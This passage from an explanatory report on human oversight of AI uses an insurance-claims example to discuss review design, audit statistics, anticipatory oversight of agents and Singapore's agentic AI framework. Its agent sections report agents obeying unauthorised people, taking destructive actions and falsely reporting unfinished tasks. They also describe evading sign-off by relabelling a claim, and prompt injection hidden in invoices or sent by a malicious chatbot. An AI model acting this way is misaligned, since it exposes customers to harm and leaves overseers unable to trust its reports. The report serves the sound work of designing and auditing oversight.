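The first is *causal power*, the ability to change the outcome. Clicking "Clear" has to release the payment. If a manager routinely restores the flags she clears, the button is only a "pseudo-option". She also needs *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge of the case and her options to see the risk and choose an action that reduces it. She doesn't need to know everything, but she does need to see the photo of the estimate as well as the figure the software took from it.

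*Self-control* means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning she wants to do the job properly. An investigator whose bonus depends on confirmed frauds might have all the power, knowledge and energy she needs and still wrong the driver.

On this account, power, knowledge and self-control together also make a person morally responsible for the result. So an insurer that gives its investigators ninety seconds and hides the photo can't fairly blame them for the false accusations that follow.

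The conditions are hard to apply as they stand. The investigator needs "sufficient" knowledge, which could mean reading the estimate or phoning the garage. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. An insurer still has to find out whether its investigators know enough, and the obvious way is to see how many wrong flags they clear.

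### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the idea into a philosophical theory that also covers civilian systems. They point out that a person can be in the loop and still control very little, for instance if her whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

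Their theory has two necessary conditions. One, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but did well only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

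A fraud model can make the same kind of mistake. If many past frauds involved garages in one district, the model may give high scores to everyone who uses a garage there, so the score doesn't track whether this driver lied. But the condition applies to the people and the software together, so the insurer could still meet it if the investigator's inquiries reliably separate honest drivers from dishonest ones. The insurer could test this with pairs of files that differ only in one important fact, such as whether the garage confirms the estimate. If both files in a pair usually get the same result, the process isn't responding to that fact.

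*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Engineers at a software firm may know how the score works without thinking about claimants, while the investigator knows the claimants but doesn't understand the model. If nobody has both kinds of understanding, the insurer fails the condition.

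Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a manager who halves the time allowed for each review in January may be responsible for a careless accusation in June.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies both conditions to an Indian ration shop's refusal to give someone food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not respond to India's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible for the refusal.

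Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions, and so be under meaningful human control, but still be used for bad ends. They also leave open whose reasons count, so a manager who wants fewer payouts and a driver who wants her car repaired could disagree about whether the fraud system meets them.

Baum and colleagues draw on a later refinement that separates immediate reasons from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A fraud team could likewise handle every flag according to the rules but ignore the insurer's promise to pay honest customers promptly. The theory is still rather abstract for developers. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observes that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet the two conditions.

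### The Dagstuhl paper

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out a common account of human oversight. Twenty of them wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks sufficiently. "Deliberate" means an organisation has to assign the work to particular people and train them for it.

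The paper's main addition is a way to divide the work into three kinds of oversight. The investigator does real-time oversight, since she can correct a result before it harms the driver. In systemic oversight, an analyst looks for patterns, such as the software repeatedly misreading phone photos. In compliance oversight, somebody checks that the insurer meets its legal and contractual duties. These people also have to talk to each other. An investigator who finds her third misread estimate in a week should be able to report it to someone who can fix the software. Robodebt lacked an effective link of this kind. Tribunals rejected individual debts, but the department kept the rule.

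Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring into steps that can fail separately. The information has to be available, the investigator has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. The insurer might leave the photo out of her file, or put it three clicks away so that she never opens it. Or she might read €1,900 on the photo and wrongly conclude that the driver inflated the claim. Intervention can fail too, if she lacks the authority or skill, or if the action isn't practical. She can't phone the garage if the call takes ten minutes and her next case is due in ninety seconds.

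The researchers tried a template based on this account in four areas, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests the template helps people think about their arrangements, but not that it reduces errors. The apparent agreement among the recent accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote the Dagstuhl paper, the account with four conditions and the paper on anticipatory oversight.

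### What an outsider could check

Together, these accounts suggest five requirements for a fraud review. European and British law have their own tests, which overlap with them.

| Requirement | For the driver's flag | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | The investigator can read the file and phone the garage | Compare the time per case with the time a careful review takes |
| Evidence independent of the score | She sees the original photo and hears the driver's account | Count the cases in which she looked for a new fact |
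| Competence | She could judge the claim without the model | Test her on files without scores |
| Authority to override without penalty | "Clear" releases the money and doesn't cost her a bonus | Follow cleared cases, and the staff who clear many |
| A way to stop the system | Someone can halt the flagging if the software is misreading estimates | Run a drill |

An explanation of the score is not independent evidence. If the explanation for flagging the claim is that €7,900 is high for this type of damage, it contains the same mistake as the score. A reviewer can find that mistake by checking the photo and asking the garage.

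Small rules can discourage overrides even if the insurer officially allows them. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may let a wrong result stand because they fear they can't justify changing it. An insurer could require the same short explanation for "Confirm" and "Clear", so that neither choice means less paperwork.

The stop mechanism also needs thought. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025), refers to a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts a high-risk system in a safe state. If stopping the fraud model also froze every payment, the investigator would rightly hesitate to stop it. A safer design would still pay small claims after a stop and send the rest to staff. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof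 of effective control. A drill would at least show whether anyone knows when to press the button.

### Ninety seconds a case

Time is the easiest requirement to check because it takes only arithmetic. Suppose five reviewers each work six hours a day and together must sign off 1,200 flagged claims in that time. They have 1,800 minutes in total, or 1.5 minutes per claim.

In the last section's example, a handler reviewed 20 refusals in a six-hour day, or one every 18 minutes. At that speed, the five reviewers can handle 100 cases a day, and reviewing all 1,200 would take 60 people. Better software might shorten each review by collecting the documents beforehand, but it would have to cut the time by more than 90% for five people to be enough.

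The average review time can also mislead. Each reviewer has 240 cases a day. If she spends 18 minutes each on 15 of them, she has 24 seconds for each of the other 225. That could be a sensible way to work if she can tell which 15 need attention. But in 24 seconds she will probably choose by looking at the score, and the model's score would then determine which of its own flags get a proper review. An auditor should ask for the spread of review times, not just the average.

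A team also needs spare time. If five people can review 100 cases a day and an average of 100 arrive, a surge in cases after a bad storm will leave a backlog that they can clear only on quiet days. People with a backlog usually hurry their reviews.

### How to measure oversight

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the investigator has a button, a training certificate and a job description. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that test whether oversight works in a particular setting. Experiments are more informative but require considerable expertise.

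*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes between how careful people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they found and fixed the problem. Its participants wore eye-tracking glasses while they evaluated an AI agent's programming work, some of which contained planted defects. An investigator could feel thorough, open every document and still miss the misread estimate. The insurer could measure her confidence with a survey and track her clicks with computer logs, but it also needs to know whether she got the case right.

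#### Planted errors

The most direct test of a review is to plant known errors among real cases. The insurer takes an old claim with a well-established outcome, changes the €1,900 to €7,900, and puts it in the queue. It must remove the case before the decision affects anyone.

Suppose reviewers catch 130 of 200 planted errors, or 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), about 3.4 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 65%, from roughly 58% to 72%. If they catch 13 of 20, the rate is the same but the interval runs from about 44% to 86%. A set of 200 tests can estimate the team's catch rate fairly well, but dividing it among five reviewers leaves 40 tests each, too few to rank them unless they differ a lot.

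The insurer also needs to know how often reviewers spoil correct results. In the last section, whether a £5,000 denial was worth reviewing depended on whether that rate was 0.5% or 2%. In 200 correct cases, reviewers would spoil one at the lower rate and four at the higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 correct cases, they would spoil 10 or 40. Measuring how often reviewers spoil correct results therefore takes far more cases than measuring how many errors they catch.

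Planted errors should also be rare and realistic. If one case in five is planted, reviewers will be more alert than usual. A team that planted one error a day among 100 cases would need 200 working days to collect its sample, but the test would hardly disturb the work. The method can't cover errors that nobody has thought of. Michigan's agency would not have planted averaged wages as an error, because it considered averaging correct.

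Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start looking for planted errors instead of judging claims.

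#### Blind second review

Another method is to give some finished cases to a second reviewer who sees neither the first decision nor the score. This covers errors that occur naturally as well as those a tester can invent.

Agreement between the two reviewers doesn't prove that their reviews are sound. If each confirms 90% of flags at random without reading anything, they will agree 82% of the time. They will also agree if they both follow the same wrong rule. When they disagree, somebody has to get more evidence to find out who is right, perhaps by calling the garage.

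#### Override rates

Many companies already record how often staff overrule the software, but a low rate can mean either that the software is rarely wrong or that reviewers miss most of its errors. Reviewers who never change a correct result will override 1.8% of results if the software is wrong in 2% of cases and they catch 90% of the errors. They will also override 1.8% if it is wrong in 18% of cases and they catch only 10% of the errors. The rate means little unless the company also knows how often the software is wrong.

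An insurer may know roughly how many of its fraud flags are wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, about 85% of the flagged claims were honest. If investigators cleared only 10% of the flags, they would confirm at least 75 false accusations for every 100 flags.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This standard is too strict for small samples. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, an operator has a 60% chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases. The argument is convincing after 1,000 cases without an override.

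*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate of changes is not necessarily good. People in badly designed jobs may change correct results to feel needed. Trends are also ambiguous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would treat shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign of fading attention, but the reviewer may have become faster. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch can help distinguish the two.

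### Which remedies work?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many remedies for software developers and for the companies that use the software. They recommend combining several, because some, such as breaks and planted errors, don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing that she is tired. The evidence for individual remedies varies a good deal.

Having people judge a case before they see the machine's answer is one of the better-supported measures. According to Sterz and colleagues, it seems to partly counter anchoring. This is easy to arrange for the repair estimate, where the handler can type in the amount from the photo and the software then alerts her if its reading differs.

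Fraud flags are harder to review independently, because the investigator knows the model flagged every file she receives. The insurer could mix unflagged claims into her queue and hide all scores until she has recorded her view. If a third of the files were unflagged, the team's 100 daily reviews would cover only 67 flags, but the insurer would learn from the other 33 how much fraud the model misses.

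Deliberate friction slows people down at important moments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest asking the reviewer, "What evidence would change your mind?" The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports the general idea of slowing people down, but it can't show whether such a question still works the two-hundredth time someone answers it. An insurer would do better to ask it before a fraud finding than on every screen.

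Software can also narrow the choice. In *conformal prediction*, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the case goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this improved accuracy on certain tasks. The method seems well suited to routing, where the software might offer "collision" or "injury" and let a handler choose. It is less suitable for accusing people of fraud, because in up to 5% of cases the right answer isn't in the set.

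The case for rotating reviewers and giving them breaks rests mostly on indirect evidence, such as the signs of fatigue in Anthropic's test. Both are easy enough to try. An insurer could rotate half its reviewers and compare the share of planted errors each half catches.

Regular practice on unaided cases is supposed to prevent loss of skill, but the colonoscopy study doesn't show how much practice that would take. If the practice cases are a random sample of claims, the insurer can also compare the handlers' decisions with the software's and investigate the differences.

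Training people on examples of the system's errors can help them recognise similar errors later, but Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of training in general as inconsistent. Giving reviewers a task they can do may matter more. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which reports on workshops about overseeing automated exam marking, starts from the problem that organisations use AI only where it is already very good, so its errors are hard to find.

 

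The workshops therefore looked for goals that overseers could achieve and would find motivating. Being told to find the model's mistakes is discouraging if there are few to find, but an investigator can check in an afternoon whether the garage wrote a particular estimate.

None of this will help much if the insurer rewards the wrong behaviour. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want companies to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to avoid giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. An insurer can do both without new software, but it may have to accept closing fewer cases per day.

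### Does proper review cost more than automation saves?

An insurer might object that all this defeats the purpose of automation. If software saves £5 a claim and a careful review costs £8, reviewing every claim loses £3 a claim. Customers would pay for the reviews through their premiums, and honest claimants would wait longer for their money.

The objection is right about reviewing everything, but small payments, routing and individual quotes mostly don't need a sign-off. It is much weaker for fraud flags, because an £8 inquiry was worth its cost in the earlier example of 100,000 claims. At that example's rates, 1,200 flags include roughly £370,000 of fraud, while all 60 reviewers would cost £9,600 a day.

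If reviewers stop half the fraud, an £8 review of a flagged claim pays for itself only when the claim is above about £100. The insurer should usually pay smaller flagged claims without review.

Choosing better software can also reduce the cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. On 1,200 cases a day, the second system would need about 115 fewer reviews, saving £920 a day. A 76% target would be far too low for accusing people of fraud, but the comparison suggests that buyers should ask how much review a system needs as well as how accurate it is.

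In some cases, a careful review will take as long as deciding the claim from scratch, so the software saves nothing. The insurer can then let the software decide alone, if the stakes are low enough, or give the decision back to a person. A ninety-second sign-off gives the driver little protection, and the insurer still pays five salaries for it.

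## How can people oversee an agent that takes thousands of steps?

Suppose an insurer gives its motor claims to an AI agent. The agent handles 400 claims a day and takes about 30 actions on each, such as opening a photo, looking up a policy or emailing a garage. That makes 12,000 actions a day. If staff spent 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals would take 50 hours a day, enough to occupy more than eight people for six hours each. Approval fatigue would probably make many of those approvals worthless.

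Reviewing whole claims wouldn't save time. At 18 minutes per claim, the pace of the careful handler in earlier examples, reviewing a day's 400 claims would take 120 hours, or 20 people. But leaving the agent alone isn't safe either. If it gets each action right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, about 3% of claims, or 12 a day, will contain at least one mistake.

Testing the agent beforehand helps, but it can't cover everything, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Companies build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take. The insurer therefore has to choose, mostly before the agent starts work, which actions deserve a person's attention.

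### Harmless steps that add up

Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with the research leader whose agent manages her correspondence. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive a disproportionate share of the refusals, although she considers supervising them one of her main duties. The agent also forwards her unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it, which seems harmless. After half a dozen such favours, her confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed.

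A claims agent could do something similar with requests for documents. It asks our driver for a clearer photo one week, the garage's registration number the next, and an original invoice the week after. A reviewer who saw only one of these requests would approve it, but the driver gives up after the ninth. Comparing customers might also reveal a pattern that no single request shows, for example that the agent sends an average of four requests to people whose garages write estimates by hand and only one to everybody else.

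Prices can drift in the same way, even across companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that pricing agents at different companies could observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude. A reviewer at one insurer would see only a small increase that matched the market.

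### Setting the terms beforehand

For such agents, Baum and colleagues recommend anticipatory oversight, which starts before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a *normative agenda*, a structured set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions for a particular job. It usually has four kinds of content:

- *Purposes* are what the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first if two conflict.
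- *Authorisation boundaries* are the actions, tools and data it may or may not use.
- *Considerations* are the values and commitments that should guide it where the rules don't settle a case.
- *Escalation triggers* are the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a person.

Before there were AI agents, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machinery, divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, so Baum and colleagues shift the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

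A manager who delegates work to an employee does much the same. But a new claims handler also picks up unwritten rules from her colleagues, such as not closing a file on someone whose husband has just died. An agent has no colleagues to learn from, so the manager has to write these rules down.

She can't foresee every case, so Baum and colleagues want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules. For example, the rule "Ask for documents only once" exists because repeated requests wear people down. That reason doesn't apply if the customer asks what else to send.

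Current agents may struggle to use such reasons well. Baum and colleagues themselves cite Kilov and colleagues (2025), who found that language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details in cluttered ones. Claim files are cluttered too, so for anything that could seriously harm a customer, a firm limit is safer than a reason the agent has to weigh.

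The work then cycles through three phases. In the specification phase, the manager writes the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on old claims. In the action phase, which Baum and colleagues call runtime, the agent works within the agenda and hands cases over when a trigger applies. In the inspection phase, the manager reviews whole claims the agent handled and patterns across many claims, then revises the agenda.

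By inspecting the work, she may discover a standard that she held but never wrote down, as with the students. She may also find that the agenda left the agent to choose between two aims. Inspection may also give customers a chance to object to something she hadn't considered. Some inspection should happen daily and some over months, because slow drift doesn't show up in a day's work.

To support all this, the software must represent reasons without reducing them to a checklist, keep records that a person can realistically compare with the agenda, and put revisions into effect promptly, according to Baum and colleagues. If the manager bans second requests on Monday and the agent still makes them on Thursday, the software fails the last requirement.

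Baum and colleagues developed their account for one person supervising her own agents, and they say it needs further work before it extends to an institution. The example below involves an insurer, where several managers may disagree, so it simplifies matters by putting the head of motor claims in charge of the agenda.

### A sample agenda for a claims agent

The agent's purpose is to pay valid claims correctly and promptly. If speed and accuracy conflict, it should favour speed for small payments and accuracy for everything else. Its boundaries might look like this:

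| The agent | Actions |
|---|---|
| may do alone | Read documents; ask the customer for missing papers once; move a claim to another queue; pay a valid claim in full, up to €600 |
| may do, but must report the same day | Ask for papers a second time; flag possible fraud and start an inquiry, giving its evidence |
| may do only after sign-off | Pay more than €600; refuse a claim; pay less than the customer claimed; close an unpaid file; pay into a bank account that changed during the claim |
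| may never do | Record a finding of fraud; send a fraud flag outside the company; discourage an appeal; change its own limits or logs |

The €600 limit is close to the amount at which review began to save more than it cost in the earlier calculation. A real insurer would work out its own figure.

The agenda also lists considerations: a customer's silence isn't evidence of dishonesty, an illegible document is usually a bad photo, and someone without a car may lose money every day. Finally, the agent must stop and hand the claim to a person if two sources for the same amount differ by more than 20%, if the customer mentions an injury or a bereavement, or if nothing has happened for ten days.

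The agent pays ordinary claims before any person sees them. For example, a man reports a cracked windscreen and uploads an invoice for €420. The agent reads the invoice, confirms that his policy covers glass, matches the number plate in the photo to the policy and finds no earlier claim for the same damage. It pays him four minutes later, after 22 actions. An auditor may pick the claim for review afterwards.

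Our driver's claim has an estimate misread as €7,900 and a fraud score of 0.83. A second program estimates the repair at about €2,000 from photographs of the damage. The two amounts differ by far more than 20%, so the agent stops and sends the claim to a handler, with both figures and the photo of the estimate. She tries to call the garage, but it is closed for the August holidays. The agent asks the driver for a new estimate and gets no reply.

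Under the agenda, the claim goes back to the handler on the tenth day. Without it, the agent might have closed the file after two weeks. The handler phones the driver, who didn't see the email and has been renting a car for €45 a day. The garage reopens and confirms the €1,900, and the handler clears the flag and signs off the payment.

The driver gets her money, but she has paid €450 for the rental car by the time anyone calls her. The agenda mentions customers without a car but doesn't let the agent do anything for them. When the head of motor claims inspects the case, she could add to the agenda that the agent should propose a part payment within two days if the damage is clearly covered and only the amount is in doubt.

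If 300 of the 400 daily claims are processed without human review and the other 100 take a person 18 minutes each, the insurer needs 30 hours of staff time a day, or five people. That is less time than approving every action would take, and the handlers spend it on the claims that most need review.

### How an agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure. Each could lead to the same wrongly closed file.

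| Failure | What goes wrong | In the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager writes an incomplete or unsuitable agenda | The agenda requires sign-off for refusals but doesn't mention closing a file |
| Translation | The software doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | The agenda covers closed files, but engineers add the sign-off only to the tool that sends refusal letters |
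| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda while it works | The sign-off works for closed files, but the agent marks her claim "withdrawn" |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the agenda | The log lists 60 withdrawn claims that nobody reads |

The driver can't tell these failures apart, but the insurer needs to, because a better agenda won't help if the agent evades it. Baum and colleagues attribute specification failures, and most inspection failures, to the person in charge of the agenda, and translation and compliance failures to the provider. They also think the person in charge owes an explanation for the harm even when she did nothing wrong.

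Compliance failures are well documented. Baum and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make live agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. Some also reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

Such false reports can go undetected for a long time. If the claims agent reports that it has paid the driver but hasn't, the log will look normal until she complains or somebody compares the log with the bank's records. An insurer that makes this comparison once a month could process another 8,000 claims before it notices. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe related problems, including agents that misrepresent a tool's results. An auditor should therefore check what happened as well as the agent's account of it.

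An agenda can also create an illusion of control. It produces documents, inspection records and a history of revisions, which might satisfy a regulator even if they changed nothing. Baum and colleagues raise this objection and call the result "oversight theatre". They reply that their account makes it easier to identify, because an agenda with real reasons in it looks different from a checklist, and reading whole claims is different from filing reports about them. The manager also has to answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

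The reply is fair, but it depends on somebody looking, and people inside the company may prefer not to. Their requirement that the agent's behaviour should change when the agenda does suggests a more practical test. An outside auditor could lower the payment limit from €600 to €300 for a batch of test claims and check whether a €420 invoice now goes to a handler. She could also ask what revisions the inspections have led to. If there have been none in a year, the first draft may have been very good, or nobody may be reading the logs.

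### Limits that don't depend on the agent

An instruction to pay no more than €600 may fail if the agent misinterprets it, or if someone hides text in an invoice telling the agent to ignore it. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies in which a malicious chatbot sometimes got an agent to open arbitrary web addresses. IMDA therefore advises companies to build limits into the surrounding system where they can. For example, a payment system that rejects every unsigned payment above €600 enforces the limit even if the agent misreads or ignores the instruction.

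IMDA's framework covers much of what an insurer would need for this. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos in January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

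Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organisations to assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Most of the framework's case studies describe companies' own systems and give few figures on errors, so they are better evidence of what companies do than of how well it works.

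#### Permissions and spending

The most basic control, known as *least privilege*, is to give an agent only the access it needs. A claims agent needs to read policies and update claim files, but it doesn't need to delete records or see staff salaries. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, applies the principle to an agent that runs its payroll. Each month, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. The agent never sees bank details, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation.

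A limit on total payments matters as much as a limit on each payment. With only the €600 limit, a malfunctioning agent could pay out €240,000 on 400 claims in a day. If the agent normally pays 300 small claims averaging €150, or €45,000 a day, a daily cap of €60,000 would stop it much sooner. The insurer should also cap payments to any one garage, because ten false invoices for €590 each would all fall under the €600 limit.

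#### Actions that someone can undo

Dayos, a software company, decided how much freedom to give an agent that handles its internal IT requests by scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to sign off. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

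Every two weeks, a reviewer audits some of the requests that the agent handled without an engineer. The employee who made each request also confirms that the agent solved the problem. This confirmation makes the system safer than a similar one for insurance claims, because an employee knows at once whether a new password works, while a driver can't easily tell whether a refusal was correct.

An insurer can make some actions easier to undo by delaying them. If the agent sends its payments in a batch at five o'clock, staff have time to cancel a bad one, and customers wait only a few hours longer.

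IMDA also recommends that systems deny an action by default if no approver is available. When the handler is off sick, this would hold back a refusal letter, but also a large payment that the driver urgently needs, so the insurer still has to arrange cover for absent staff.

#### Stopping the agent and releasing it slowly

The insurer also needs a quick way to stop the agent. An agent that takes 12,000 actions in ten hours takes 20 a minute. If staff need half an hour to find someone with the authority to stop it, the agent will take another 600 actions, enough for about 20 claims.

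Afterwards, they have to know how far each unfinished claim got, so the agent must not be able to edit its own logs. The logs should record what it did and what each tool returned because, as IMDA warns, an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

A gradual release limits the damage from early mistakes. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff and only for lower-risk systems. It also left out one common way of connecting agents to outside tools. It then began to extend the agents to other agencies and planned to add contractors later. An insurer could start with windscreen claims in one region and have the agent propose payments for a month before it makes any.

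Tests before release can also expose gaps in the agenda. In the Google trial, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning showed it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. A line in its instructions might have prevented this, but nobody had thought to write one.

### What a clean audit proves

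Once the agent is running, auditors can read only a sample of its work. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the audit gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean files quickly gives the same result. At 400 claims a day, a 1% error rate still means four bad claims a day, or about 1,000 in a working year.

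The auditor would need about 3,000 clean files to support an error rate below 0.1%. Reviewing them would take her 900 hours at 18 minutes each. She may also miss errors. If she spots only 65% of them, the 300 clean files support only a rate below about 1.5%, or six bad claims a day.

Reviewers also learn little about rare situations from a random sample. If the agent makes a second request for documents in 2% of claims, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the agent mishandles a third of such claims, there is a 9% chance that all six will have been handled correctly. The insurer should sample these claims separately and review a larger share of them than of other claims.

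Sampling can also be slow to find errors. If the agent mishandles one of its 400 claims each day and an auditor checks ten of them, she has a 2.5% chance of finding that day's error. On average, she will take 40 working days to find the first one, and by then the agent will have mishandled about 40 claims.

Automatic alarms can catch errors that affect totals much faster. A sudden rise in withdrawn claims, for example, would show up the same day. The insurer also has to compare groups of customers, for instance to see whether people with handwritten estimates get more requests than others.

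### Scales of autonomy

Several organisations have published scales of how much freedom an agent has. IMDA adapted its four-level scale from one published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

| Step | For a claims agent |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | A handler approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | A handler approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time |
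| Agent operates, human approves | A handler approves only critical steps, such as payments above €600 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nobody approves anything, though an auditor may check the work later |

The agent in the sample agenda works at more than one level. It routes claims at the last level but needs approval for refusals and large payments. A company that says its agent is at a particular level may therefore be describing only part of the agent's work.

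Scales are still useful for deciding how much checking an agent needs before release. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts its agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels get quick approval, while those at the highest will need software that enforces the company's rules while they work.

Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on a single scale, because several sources of risk can vary separately. They distinguish how much authority an agent has, how long its goals, memory and access last, and how directly its actions affect the world. A claims agent that follows a fixed script has little freedom to plan, but if it has access to the whole claims account, it can do far more damage than an agent that plans freely but can only read files. IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's autonomy from the range of actions open to it.

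Zhu and Cai propose *justified delegation* as a rule of thumb. It means giving an agent more scope only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and recover from them, and that human control suits the task. An insurer that wanted to raise its agent's payment limit from €600 to €1,000 could first show that audit results at the current limit were good and that it had recovered some wrong payments. Good results with windscreen claims wouldn't justify letting the agent refuse injury claims.

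### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as they give up more control. Such agents, the highest level on the paper's scale of autonomy, can write and run new code, so they aren't limited to tools that somebody chose for them. The researchers worry most about safety risks, because these can kill people.

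The later paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi strengthens the argument. If neither testing nor supervision can reliably catch a dangerous plan, restricting what the agent can do is the main protection left, and a fully autonomous agent would have no such restrictions.

One objection to requiring human review is that people also make mistakes, and waiting for them can do harm. This is a good argument for letting software approve an insurance claim for a cracked windscreen. It is much weaker for an agent that can write its own tools, because such an agent could start taking 12,000 unfamiliar actions a day, which a careless claims handler could not.

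Another objection is that autonomy is a poor measure of danger. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory system that runs only approved procedures behind safety interlocks may be more trustworthy than an agent with a seemingly less important job but unrestricted access to networks and passwords. Mitchell and her co-authors could accept this, because the laboratory system isn't fully autonomous in their sense.

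The claims agent in the example isn't fully autonomous either, because it can't change its own limits. It would be much closer to full autonomy if it could write a program to send the money another way after a payment was rejected. Whether the insurer should use the agent depends largely on whether it can get around its limits.

Baum and colleagues think the agents now in use probably don't meet their three requirements for the software, and that companies should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. They therefore agree with Mitchell and her co-authors in opposing some of the agents a company might want to deploy today, though they would allow those agents later if the software improved. On both views, an agent that handles windscreen claims with a €600 limit could be acceptable, but one that refused injury claims and rewrote its own procedures would not be.

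## What do European and British rules require?

Neither the EU nor the UK requires a person to sign off on every automated decision. Both restrict software from making decisions alone when they seriously affect someone, and usually let that person ask for a human review. The main difference is that an EU insurer needs a legal exception to let software refuse a claim by itself, while a British insurer usually needs only safeguards. The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties, but they cover fewer insurance systems than people often assume.

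### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions that software makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing our driver's claim has a legal effect because it concerns money that her insurer may owe her under a contract. Sending the claim to a particular queue normally doesn't have such an effect, though it might if the claim then waited there for a year.

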